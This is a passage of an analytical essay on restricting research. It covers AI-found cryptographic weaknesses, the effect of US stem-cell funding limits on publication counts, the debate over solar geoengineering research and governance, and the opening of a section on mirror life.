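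The NSA has not published its reasons, but some are easy to guess. AI can now find a weakness in months, while organisations take years to replace their cryptography. Throughout that time, a company must keep each new finding secret from foreign spies. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them later. Rivals can learn even from a vague announcement that there is something to find, as they did from the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

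Whether research or restraint is safer depends on how likely a hostile government is to learn of a weakness each year and how long the world takes to replace the vulnerable systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 10% chance each year of finding the weakness by itself, and that without any warning replacement takes eight years. The chance that the government finds it in time to use it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Now suppose a friendly company finds the weakness first. Its warning cuts the replacement time to three years, but the risk of theft raises the government's yearly chance to 15%. The chance that the government gets it in time falls to 1 − 0.85³, or 39%.

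Research loses its advantage if theft raises the yearly chance to 25%, which gives 58% over three years. It also loses its advantage if the warning does less to speed up replacement. If replacement still takes six years, the chance over that period is 62%, even with the lower risk of theft.

So far the warning has had a mixed effect. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, OpenAI and Anthropic cut years from their own plans, and Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one widely used system. But Britain kept its 2031 and 2035 deadlines, and the NCSC used the news to press organisations to meet them. Whitehouse complained that some had treated the dates as optional.

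Two companies succeeded separately within months of each other, but they have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, rivals may soon find them too, and if they didn't, there are probably more to find. Neither case suggests a lead as long as IBM's 16 years. But both companies are American and among the world's leaders in AI, so the timing shows little about how far behind a foreign laboratory is.

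A full pause would sacrifice the warning, and on this evidence Goldwasser has the stronger argument. The narrower request is harder to dismiss, because a small, well-guarded team could keep finding weaknesses while reducing the risk of theft. Goldwasser's own position leaves room for something like it. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could tell defenders about a weakness or keep it for its own use, and outsiders would be no better placed to know which than they were with DES. The group of cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers asked AI companies to share much more, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them.

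Withholding details has drawbacks even when it is justified. Some mathematicians blamed Anthropic's two weeks of secrecy over the lattice papers for the public alarm. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Two weeks was enough for more than 20 cryptographers to assess the work, and it is short compared with the years organisations need to replace their encryption.

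## Human embryonic stem cells: measuring what a funding restriction did

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cells that scientists had already obtained. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, and scientists hoped to use them to study diseases and grow replacement tissue. To obtain the cells, a laboratory had to destroy a human embryo about five days old.

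Many Americans thought this was morally wrong. Nobody feared that the cells would cause a catastrophe, so the case differs from those of the weapons and microbes that other governments and scientists had tried to restrain. But several teams measured the policy's effect on American research in more detail than anyone has done for the hydrogen bomb or recombinant DNA.

Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on why people object to the research. A ban on making a dangerous virus achieves little if a foreign laboratory makes it anyway, because an epidemic can cross borders. But a funding restriction can satisfy people who mainly want taxpayers to have no part in destroying embryos, even if all the work moves abroad. People who want fewer embryos destroyed anywhere have more reason to worry about such a move. The studies counted papers, so they cannot show whether laboratories destroyed fewer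 embryos.

### What the government would pay for

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Thomson took money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH decided that it could fund studies of cells that others had derived. It invited applications, but George W. Bush took office before it had awarded any grants, and his administration put the applications on hold.

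*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes the compromise that followed. A stem-cell *line* is a population of cells that descends from one embryo and keeps dividing in the laboratory. Scientists could use federal money to study lines that already existed when Bush made his announcement, but not to create or study newer ones. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money, just as the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had not bound private companies.

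This was the first federal money for the field, and by 2005 it came to about $24 million a year. Many scientists still saw the policy as a restriction, because they had expected better terms. The approved lines also disappointed them. Only 21 of the 78 were fit for research, according to *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014). Most of the older lines were contaminated by the mouse cells used to grow them, so they had little value for treating patients. A scientist with a federal grant who wanted to use private money to study newer lines had to set up a separate laboratory.

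In March 2009 President Obama lifted the restriction on studying newer lines. Scientists still could not use federal money to derive them.

### Estimating what Americans would have published

Furman and his colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a restricted field with the change in a similar field that had no restriction. They chose it because the whole field was growing, so a count of American papers before and after 2001 would reveal little. A comparison with foreign papers would also mislead, because other countries were investing more in science and the American share of many fields was shrinking anyway.

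Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers in the restricted field before the policy, and that afterwards the Americans publish 150 and the foreign scientists 300. In the unrestricted field, American output also starts level with foreign output but falls to 80% of it. If the same had happened in the restricted field without the policy, the Americans would have published 240 papers there, so their actual output is 37.5% lower than expected. The method works only if, without the policy, American output would have changed relative to foreign output in the same way in both fields.

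Furman and colleagues chose RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes, as the unrestricted field. RNAi research also began with an American breakthrough in 1998. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi each year up to 2007.

| Year | American follow-on work, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% below |
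| 2002 | 58% below |
| 2003 | 60% below |
| 2004 | 33% below |
| 2005 | 26% below |
| 2006 | 34% below |
| 2007 | 21% below |

The paper's summary gives a shortfall of 35 to 40%, which is roughly the average from 2002 to 2007. The shortfall was larger than that at first and smaller later. By 2007 it was small enough to be due to chance, but American scientists may not have fully caught up, because the margin of error for that year runs from about half the expected output to 20% above it.

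The policy can have caused little of the drop in 2001, because a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists did not know what the new president would fund. But they also estimate that American work was 36% below the expected level in 1999, before the election. That dip, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, suggests that single-year estimates are unreliable for the period when the field was so small.

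They also compared American work with unrelated papers from the same journals and found it 46% below expectation in 2002 and 2003 and 22% below in 2004 to 2007. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36% below expectation in the first two years and showed no shortfall afterward. Every comparison shows a substantial early loss, but the size of the later loss depends on the comparison.

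Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem cells because American scientists could have switched from human embryonic cells to mouse cells. But switching would have increased American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, whereas it looks smaller than in the comparison with RNAi. The policy may have discouraged Americans from working on stem cells of any kind, or Americans may have done unusually well in RNAi.

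### Studies that found little or no decline

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and recorded the country of every author. The American share was 34%, compared with 34% in RNAi and 29% in research on other stem cells over the same years.

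These shares combine 12 years in which the field grew enormously. By the same count, scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the 12-year total, so even if Americans had published none of them, the overall American share would hardly have changed. The yearly figures do show the United States lagging at first behind countries with more permissive rules.

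Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, counted only papers whose authors had done experiments with the cells. American groups led 41.2% of these papers from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6% from 2007 to 2011. Other scientists also cited the American papers more often than average. But the comparison starts after the policy took effect, so the American share could already have fallen by then.

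Löser and colleagues also criticise the comparison with RNAi. Any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up RNAi, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive. This probably explains why RNAi research grew much faster. But the difficulty of working with stem cells would distort the estimate of the American shortfall only if it held back Americans more than foreigners, and Löser and colleagues do not show that it did.

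Moon and Cho divided the research by type because they expected the policy to affect some scientists more than others. They found 993 papers from 1998 to 2008. Most were about differentiation, in which stem cells turn into specialised cells such as nerve or muscle. Far fewer were about derivation, the creation of new lines from embryos. The American share of derivation research fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. Over the same three periods, the American share of all research on the cells rose from 22% to 31%.

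The apparent sharp fall in derivation research is based on only two American papers in the first period and five in the second. Bush's policy also didn't take derivation funding away from these scientists, because federal money could not pay for deriving lines before 2001 either. But it did make their work less valuable, because colleagues who depended on federal grants could no longer study any line they created.

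### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Furman and colleagues found most of the loss before 2004, while the other studies cover years in which the field was many times larger. But dates cannot explain all of the disagreement. For 2003, Furman and colleagues found American work 60% below the expected level, while Löser and colleagues found that American groups led 14 of the world's 31 experimental papers, or 45%.

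The two teams counted different things. A scientist can cite Thomson's discovery in a paper about mice, or use human cells without citing any of the 16 early papers. With only 31 papers in a year, a few more also change the share considerably.

They also defined a loss differently. Löser and colleagues looked for a decline in the American share, whereas Furman and colleagues asked whether the share was lower than it would have been without the restriction. Both can be right, since a share can hold steady and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. Americans led 67% of papers on a newer, unrestricted kind of stem cell in 2008, and 49% in 2011. The comparison is imperfect because that field had its own history, but a steady 41% in embryonic stem cells, a field Americans had opened up, may still have been disappointing.

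The policy probably caused a real loss for two or three years, while the field was small, but did little to reduce the number of American papers in the long run. The size of the early loss is much less certain than the published percentages suggest.

### Money from elsewhere

American research began to recover in 2004, five years before the government changed its policy. Universities with rich donors recovered first. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues found that the 25 leading American research universities had almost caught up after 2003, but other American institutions had not fully caught up by 2007. The restriction on federal money did the most harm to scientists who had no other source of funding.

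Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001. Vakili and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2010, Americans in the field worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, against 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 70% of American papers about derivation and 37% of those about differentiation. Some of the work had presumably moved abroad, but Americans were still taking part in it and learning from it.

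State governments eventually provided more money than the NIH was spending, and possibly more than the policy had withheld. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year for work on human embryonic stem cells, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. But state money arrived too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005.

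In *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, Staudt and a co-author estimated what California's programme achieved by comparing the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the programme began. The real California produced 20% more papers on stem cells of all kinds, but the average quality of its papers changed little.

Some of that increase may have been research that other states lost. Vakili and colleagues found that, after about 2007, the number of papers fell in states without a programme. If scientists or projects moved to California, its output would rise and that of the comparison states would fall, so the 20% would overstate the national gain. A separate study of four state programmes, described in Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*, found that California and Connecticut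 gained a larger share of the field's papers.

### Cells that need no embryo

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells by switching on a few genes. The following year Yamanaka's group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. Scientists can make these *induced pluripotent stem cells* from a patient's skin, without an embryo, so they are a substitute in Sandberg's sense.

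The new cells did not immediately make research on embryonic cells unnecessary. Löser and colleagues found 218 papers from 2007 to 2011 in which researchers used embryonic cells only for comparison with induced cells. The substitute therefore depended partly on the research it was meant to replace, and a worldwide ban on embryonic cells would have made induced cells harder to test. American groups led more of the early work on induced cells than Japanese groups did, even though the method came from Japan.

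American policy now relies on this substitute. In January 2026 the NIH stopped approving new embryonic lines while it reviewed whether scientists still needed them. In its notice, the NIH (2026) said that it had approved no new line since December 2023, and that its spending on induced cells was rising while spending on embryonic ones had levelled off. In the NIH's announcement, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., spoke of moving "beyond practices becoming obsolete". Scientists may still use federal money to study the 503 lines the NIH had already approved.

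The ISSCR, an international society of stem-cell scientists, replied that continued funding for embryonic cells was essential. In *Public Comment*, written for the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, Louttit (2026) urged the NIH to stop funding embryonic stem-cell research and spend the money on research that raised no moral conflict. The NIH closed its consultation on 24 April 2026 and does not appear to have announced a decision since.

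The pause resembles Bush's policy, but it affects scientists much less. They have 503 lines to choose from instead of 21, more than 200 of those lines carry mutations linked to diseases, and scientists can use induced cells for many of the same purposes.

### South Korea's false lead

In 2004 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced that his team had cloned a human embryo and derived a stem-cell line from it. In 2005 he reported 11 more lines, each supposedly matched to a particular patient. If the claims had been true, South Korea would have been years ahead in one of the most promising parts of the field. Moon and Cho recall that the news caused a stir among American scientists about restrictive stem-cell policies.

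Hwang had fabricated the results. A university investigation exposed the fraud within months of the second paper, and the journal Science retracted both papers in January 2006. If the American government had dropped its restrictions to catch up, it would have been responding to an advance that had not happened. Soviet leaders had made a similar mistake about American work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948.

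Measurements of a rival's progress can depend on very few results. Moon and Cho report that South Korea's share of derivation research rose by about eight percentage points after 2001, but their other figures imply that the rise came from three papers. Moon and Cho do not mention excluding retracted work, so Hwang's papers may account for part of the rise.

Other countries made real advances. Israeli, Australian and British scientists were among the pioneers, and Israel produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 1% of those on RNAi. But a government deciding whether to relax a restriction needs to know whether other laboratories have repeated a rival's result. Nobody could repeat Hwang's, but Americans debated their policy before they knew that.

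### Licensing in Britain and prohibition in Germany

Britain also regulated the research because of the moral status of embryos, but it did so by licensing laboratories. Since 1991, all research on human embryos there, publicly or privately funded, has required a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The law forbids keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. In 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to include stem-cell research. *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* (Luo and Matthews, 2013) describes the system as permissive but highly regulated.

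Britain was in some ways stricter with private laboratories than the United States, where a company in most states could derive new lines without federal permission. But British scientists with a licence could use public money for the whole project, and they knew in advance what the rules allowed. Knowing the rules helped, if Furman and colleagues are right that uncertainty alone reduced American output in 2001. Britain's share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was 8%, compared with 6% in each comparison field. This may reflect early expertise as well as the licensing system, but licensing clearly did not drive the research away.

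Germany banned scientists from deriving new lines but let them import lines that laboratories abroad had made before a fixed date. Bush's policy also had a cut-off date, but the German rule applied to everyone, not just people with federal grants. Germany's share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was 4%, half its share of research on other stem cells.

Across all ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as restrictive, the share was 11%, compared with 28% for other stem cells. Without Japan, which Moon and Cho classed as permissive, the figures are 7% and 19%, so the pattern does not depend on including it. Some of these countries may have had little interest in the research to begin with, but the contrast with the United States is large. Laws that covered all research seem to have reduced a country's output much more than a rule that covered only one source of money.

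### Whether the field slowed worldwide

The studies mostly measured American research relative to that of other countries. The American share can fall because foreign scientists did more, which would mean the restriction displaced research, or because Americans did less and nobody replaced them, which would mean it delayed research everywhere.

Suppose Americans would have written half of the world's papers in 2003 without the restriction, but wrote 60% fewer because of it. If foreign scientists' output had not changed, the world total would have been 30% lower. Foreign scientists would have had to write 60% more papers to make up the loss.

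Leaving the American shortfall aside, Furman and colleagues estimate that in 2002 and 2003, research building on the early papers was about 7% above the level one would expect from RNAi. Taken literally, this means foreign scientists did not make up for most of the missing American work, so the field slowed a little. But the margin of error runs from more than 40% below the expected level to about double it, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether foreign scientists made up for the missing work or the field slowed.

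Other evidence that foreign scientists saw an opportunity comes from interviews cited by Vakili and colleagues. People in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference in the field. The interviews do not show how much extra work followed, or whether Americans would otherwise have done that work sooner.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of progress. Thomson's 1998 paper mattered more than dozens of later ones, and a missing paper might have been trivial or a breakthrough. Counts leave out patents, drug development, and young scientists who chose another field. Measuring the delay in medicine would require an estimate of how much earlier a particular treatment would have reached patients if the better cell lines had qualified for federal money in 2001, and none of these studies includes one.

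## Solar geoengineering: whether research informs a decision or prepares deployment

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that would change the climate. Many opponents want to restrict the research anyway, because they think studying the technology makes governments and companies more likely to use it. Supporters of the research answer that governments may soon have to decide whether to use the technology, or how to respond if another country does, and that governments need evidence for either decision.

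The most studied method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*. Aircraft would spray a gas such as sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, above most of the weather, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C over the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026).

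The droplets stay up for only 12 to 18 months, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Keeping warming below 1.5°C this way would take at least a century, according to *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026).

### What the climate models predict

By 2025 the Earth had warmed by 1.4°C, and current emissions point to around 2°C by 2050, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, POST. Climate models suggest that aerosol injection could offset much of this warming, but unevenly. In simulations by GeoMIP, an international project, injections held the global temperature steady while carbon dioxide kept rising, but average rainfall fell. In simulations published in 2022 that aimed to hold warming near 1.5°C, most of the world cooled, but part of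 the North Atlantic may have warmed. Other models predict worse droughts in sub-Saharan Africa and stronger tropical storms in the Atlantic.

Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, told the journalist Roberts (*Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, 2026) that scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics of the aerosols. Sulphur droplets could also damage the ozone layer, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

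A short trial would be fairly easy to reverse, which Collingridge would have counted in its favour. If a government disliked the results, it could stop, and the climate would return to its earlier state within months or a few years. Stopping after decades of use would be dangerous, because if emissions had continued and the droplets had been offsetting 1°C of warming, that whole degree would return within a few years.

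### The case for learning first

Poulin cites estimates that aerosol injection would cost from $500 million per decade to $2.5 billion per year, and many governments could afford even the higher figure. In 2021 American intelligence agencies warned of an increasing chance that countries would test and deploy the technology on their own, according to The Wire China (2022).

Suppose one country started spraying and its neighbour then suffered a drought. The neighbour's government would want to know whether the spraying had caused the drought and what would happen if the spraying stopped suddenly. Without earlier research, it could only guess or rely on the country that was spraying for answers. Gruener makes a similar argument about governments that might want to use the technology themselves. She told Roberts that people discuss it as a way to buy time while the world cuts emissions, but that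 nobody has the evidence to judge whether it would work.

This claim is milder than the first-mover argument. To recognise and judge another country's deployment, a government needs climate models, satellites and measurements of volcanic eruptions, but not its own fleet of aircraft. The claim therefore supports modelling and monitoring much more strongly than it supports developing particles and spraying equipment.

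Companies also use this argument to justify the equipment. Yanai Yedvab heads Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company developing a reflective particle. *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, a Deutsche Welle article republished by LatestLY, reports him as saying that nobody should want governments to discover in a decade that they need the technology while the engineering remains unfinished. He may be right, though his company would profit if governments decided to use it.

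### The case against the research itself

Mary Church, a campaigner at the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that research and experiments make an extreme idea seem normal, speed up its development and commit politicians to it. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026), she places solar geoengineering with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and human cloning among the technologies whose development she thinks governments must prevent.

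Research does seem to have built organised support. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by a former supporter of the research, describes how an idea once used mainly to provoke people came to attract funders, start-ups and new organisations that campaign for more research. About a fifth of the money so far has gone to non-profits that raise awareness or advocate policies.

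A larger constituency may make deployment more likely, but not inevitable. The United States worked on biological weapons for about 25 years, with a much larger constituency inside its armed forces, and then gave them up. Research can also give opponents better arguments. The predictions about drought came from modellers, and Church cites more than twenty years of peer-reviewed work to argue that nobody can test or control the technology.

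Opponents also fear that politicians will use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. So far the research has taken very little money from other climate policies. It received about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025. But politicians can use the excuse even if the research gets little funding, and nobody has measured how much the idea has weakened any government's climate policy.

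Gernot Wagner and Adrien Fabre used game theory to argue that countries reluctant to cut emissions might agree to deeper cuts if they feared that others would otherwise turn to geoengineering, according to Axios' *The game theory of using geoengineering to fight climate change*. This requires the reluctant countries to fear geoengineering more than they dislike cutting emissions. A government that regarded geoengineering as a cheap solution would be less willing to cut emissions.

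### What a small experiment can reveal

POST describes small outdoor experiments as releasing either no material or between a kilogram and a ton. Harvard scientists planned one such experiment, SCoPEx, in which a high-altitude balloon would release chalk particles and instruments would measure how the particles spread and reflected light. Such measurements could help settle disagreements about aerosol physics and make climate models more accurate.

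Small experiments could not show what years of spraying would do to the monsoon. A kilogram of chalk has no measurable effect on rainfall, and the effects that worry people most appear only when the whole atmosphere responds. Intermediate experiments could release up to 1,000 tonnes, but at that scale it becomes harder to tell a test from a small deployment.

Even full deployment might not settle arguments about rainfall quickly, because rainfall varies so much anyway. Suppose a scientist compares equal numbers of years before and during the spraying, and counts a change as real only if it is at least twice its standard error. The number of years needed in each period is then

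years = 8 × (normal year-to-year variation ÷ change caused by spraying)²

If a region's rainfall normally varies by 15% from year to year and spraying reduces it by 5%, scientists need 72 years of data with spraying and 72 years without it to detect the change. If spraying reduces rainfall by 15%, eight years of each are enough. These numbers are invented, and scientists can shorten the wait by combining models with data from many regions. But a country that blamed its drought on a neighbour's spraying would then depend heavily on the models, and small experiments can improve only parts of them.

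Church is therefore right that research before deployment cannot settle the large-scale effects. The research can still be useful, because if careful work leaves the regional effects very uncertain, a government has learned a good reason not to deploy.

### Treaties with gaps

An earlier taboo may have restrained this research for decades. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists studied how to control the climate, partly for military purposes. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that Möller and Young think would effectively have banned solar geoengineering. The United States insisted on weaker wording. The resulting treaty prohibits hostile changes to the environment, and most lawyers don't regard it as an obstacle to solar geoengineering. Even so, few scientists seriously pursued the subject until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called for research in 2006. Interest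 in environmental warfare never disappeared, but leaders in both superpowers took steps to limit it, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when only one side holds back.

In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity treaty agreed to what many people call a de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering. The moratorium is vaguely worded, exempts small experiments, and may cover only projects that harm biodiversity, according to The Verge. Church, however, thinks it already rules out outdoor experiments. The United States, where most recent launches have taken place, never joined the treaty.

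At a UN meeting in Nairobi in 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert panel to study the risks and opportunities of solar geoengineering. African and Pacific island countries, Mexico and Colombia opposed it, and critics saw the panel as a way to make the technology respectable. The proposal failed, as did another for a stricter ban.

### Harvard, Mexico and the American states

Harvard scientists began planning SCoPEx in 2015. They planned to test the balloon over Sweden in 2021, but Indigenous and environmental groups objected and the flight never took place. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers who were spraying salt particles to learn how to brighten clouds over the sea. No law had forbidden either project, but Harvard gave way to public opposition and the University of Washington to a local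 government.

In 2022 the founders of the start-up Make Sunsets began releasing balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, using gas they had made by burning fungicide on a grill. They paid for the launches partly by selling "cooling credits". In 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such releases. The company moved to Nevada and California and was still launching balloons in February 2026, when the total on its website was 213.

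Mexico's ban therefore displaced the work almost at once, since a company that needs only balloons and gas can move easily. But the work was very small in scale. In 2025 the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide. According to Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky*, the company says that one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Even if that is true, all its balloons offset the warming from about 100,000 tonnes for one year, while the world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes annually.

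Tennessee banned deployment in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Legislators have proposed more than 44 state bans on solar geoengineering, weather control or similar activities. In Poulin's list, which runs to October 2025, nearly all the bills on aerosol injection would forbid its use, and only two, in Maine and Texas, would also forbid research. Some legislators confuse the technology with "chemtrails", poisons that conspiracy theorists believe aircraft secretly spray. These bans probably have little direct effect on research because most of it is done on computers. A company can also launch from another state. But the bans may discourage universities from proposing outdoor work.

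### Whether companies filled a gap

Universities dropped their experiments while a company was raising more money than any government or foundation had committed to the field. Public opposition may have driven the work into private hands, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The best figures come from the non-profit organisation SRM360. The table shows the totals in SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026).

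| Source of money | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and other donors | $102 million | $101 million |
| Governments | $87.5 million | About $53 million |
| Commercial investors | $77.5 million | None known |
| Total | $267 million | $154 million |

In November 2026 SRM360 removed $9.1 million that had mostly paid for other research at a German institute and moved $3.7 million of donations into the earlier period. According to SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026), these corrections changed its totals only slightly. POST gives a much higher figure of around $340 million, half of it public, and there is no agreement on what should count.

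All the counts show funding growing steeply. SRM360 found $19.1 million for 2011 to 2015 and $214 million for 2021 to 2025. Two researchers writing for the campaign group Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement estimated less than $6 million for 2020, $30 million for 2024 and $120 million for 2025, half of which was Stardust's latest investment. SRM360's totals imply a smaller figure for 2025, about $75 million. This is the difference between the $191.7 million it had counted by the end of 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and its total a year later, though it also revised its data in between.

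Stardust raised $15 million in 2023 and $60 million in 2025. The first investment came a year before Harvard formally gave up, so that decision cannot have caused it. The failure of the Swedish flight in 2021 could have, but the funding records contain no evidence that it did. Global temperatures reached a record in 2023, and investors may have expected governments to want the product one day.

The scientists and the public money don't seem to have gone to companies either. David Keith, who used to run Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, now leads a centre at the University of Chicago. The centre had $2.5 million in 2025 and expects $14.6 million more over three years, according to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*. British public funding grew a great deal after Harvard's cancellation. University research as a whole expanded, even though opponents stopped particular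 outdoor experiments.

A better argument for displacement is that protests work best against institutions that care about public approval, such as universities. Make Sunsets went ahead despite widespread criticism from scientists. If opponents can stop only the most accountable researchers, less accountable ones will do a larger share of the outdoor work. Companies also have a financial interest in deployment, so this shift would strengthen the constituency that opponents fear. Stardust plans to patent its particle and has hired a law firm to lobby the American government. It also pays some university researchers, which blurs the line between academic and commercial work.

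But Stardust has also been cautious about outdoor tests. It had planned to begin them in spring 2026 but dropped that plan in May. According to Church, Yedvab told The New York Times that the company would now test outdoors only with a government that set the rules. Keith doubts that private money suits this field, because a decision to cool the planet depends on public trust and buyers cannot easily test the product.

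### Research allowed, deployment discouraged

Britain provides about 94% of the money that governments have committed to solar geoengineering research from 2026 onwards. Most of it comes from ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research and has a budget of £56.8 million for "climate cooling". POST reports that ARIA will support five small outdoor experiments. The British government opposes deployment and has no plans for it, but wants to understand the risks. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers told MPs that ARIA has appointed an independent committee to oversee the outdoor work and does not intend to hold a public consultation.

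On 21 April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, called for a moratorium on deployment to reinforce the 2010 decision. On 12 May the UN Environment Programme published a working paper that concluded that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution. The paper also stressed that small outdoor experiments can reveal little, but still recommended more research.

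Church, who describes both documents, welcomes the caution but rejects the compromise of a moratorium on deployment that lets experiments continue, which she calls a Trojan horse. Her worry is reasonable if researchers move in small steps towards larger releases. A fixed limit on how much material can be released would address it more directly than a ban on modelling.

Other countries could probably check compliance with a moratorium on deployment, which is an advantage over a research ban. Cooling the planet would take regular flights for years, and a large layer of droplets would be visible to satellites. In that respect, a moratorium resembles the test ban that Fermi and Rabi had in mind for the hydrogen bomb. Smaller or disguised releases would be harder to detect, which worries the security officials whose views Möller and Young cite.

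Winds carry the droplets around the world, so a country that refuses to deploy cannot keep another country's droplets out of its own sky. This is a problem for some people's preference to leave the decision to each country, as a matter of sovereignty over its own weather. Sovereignty might include a right to an unaltered climate, which would count against every unilateral deployment. If it includes a right to cool one's own territory, governments will have conflicting rights that no court can easily settle.

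Möller and Young expect rivalry to drive much of what governments do. They note that members of Congress have often asked whether rival powers are studying solar geoengineering, and much less often whether it would help the climate. They also warn that models of badly designed deployment could help a hostile government plan such a deployment. Yet there is little public sign of a race. China has reported only $1.8 million of funding, although information about its work is scarce.

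### A negotiation that failed

In September 2026 Danielle Young, Möller's co-author, ran an exercise at Queen Mary University of London to see how such rivalry might play out. ARIA pays for part of her research time. According to TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male*, a few dozen scientists, soldiers, former officials and international relations specialists played governments, campaign groups, Indigenous peoples and technology companies. They sat on an imaginary UN committee that met in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028. No player knew all the facts.

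The American and Chinese players refused from the start to sign anything that would limit research in their national interest or let the other side get ahead. Then the Russian players received an invented intelligence report about an aircraft near the Bering Strait, supposedly part of an American programme. The Americans called it disinformation and began to suspect China, which was not running any experiments in the scenario but had offered a technology exchange to the player representing SpaceX. Delegations accused each other and walked out.

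The players never reached an agreement, according to Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026). In the later rounds, news of climate disasters hardly changed anyone's position, players often ignored the scientific evidence experts had prepared, and a fictional campaign group with fossil-fuel money made cooperation harder.

The players' indifference to the evidence gives some reason to doubt that research will guide decisions. But the players had a few hours, no voters to answer to and no real droughts at home. The organisers had also planted the false report and the obstructive campaign group, and they say the exercise is not a prediction. It shows one way talks could fail, but not how likely that is. The organisers would have to run the scenario many times with different players, leaving the false report out of some runs,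 to find out whether it changed the outcome.

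## Mirror life: a limit set before anyone can build it

Scientists may have no safe way to test mirror life, because a mirror organism that escaped could multiply. By contrast, they can test solar geoengineering with a kilogram of chalk and stop if they dislike the result.

A mirror organism would be a living thing, most likely a bacterium, made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Many of these molecules can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use the same one. Their proteins contain left-handed building blocks and their DNA right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism. Scientists might make one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the American research organisation RAND.

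### What scientists fear

Immune systems detect microbes using molecules that fit the microbes' own, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight it off. The viruses and tiny predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It would find less to eat than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, so it might not starve.

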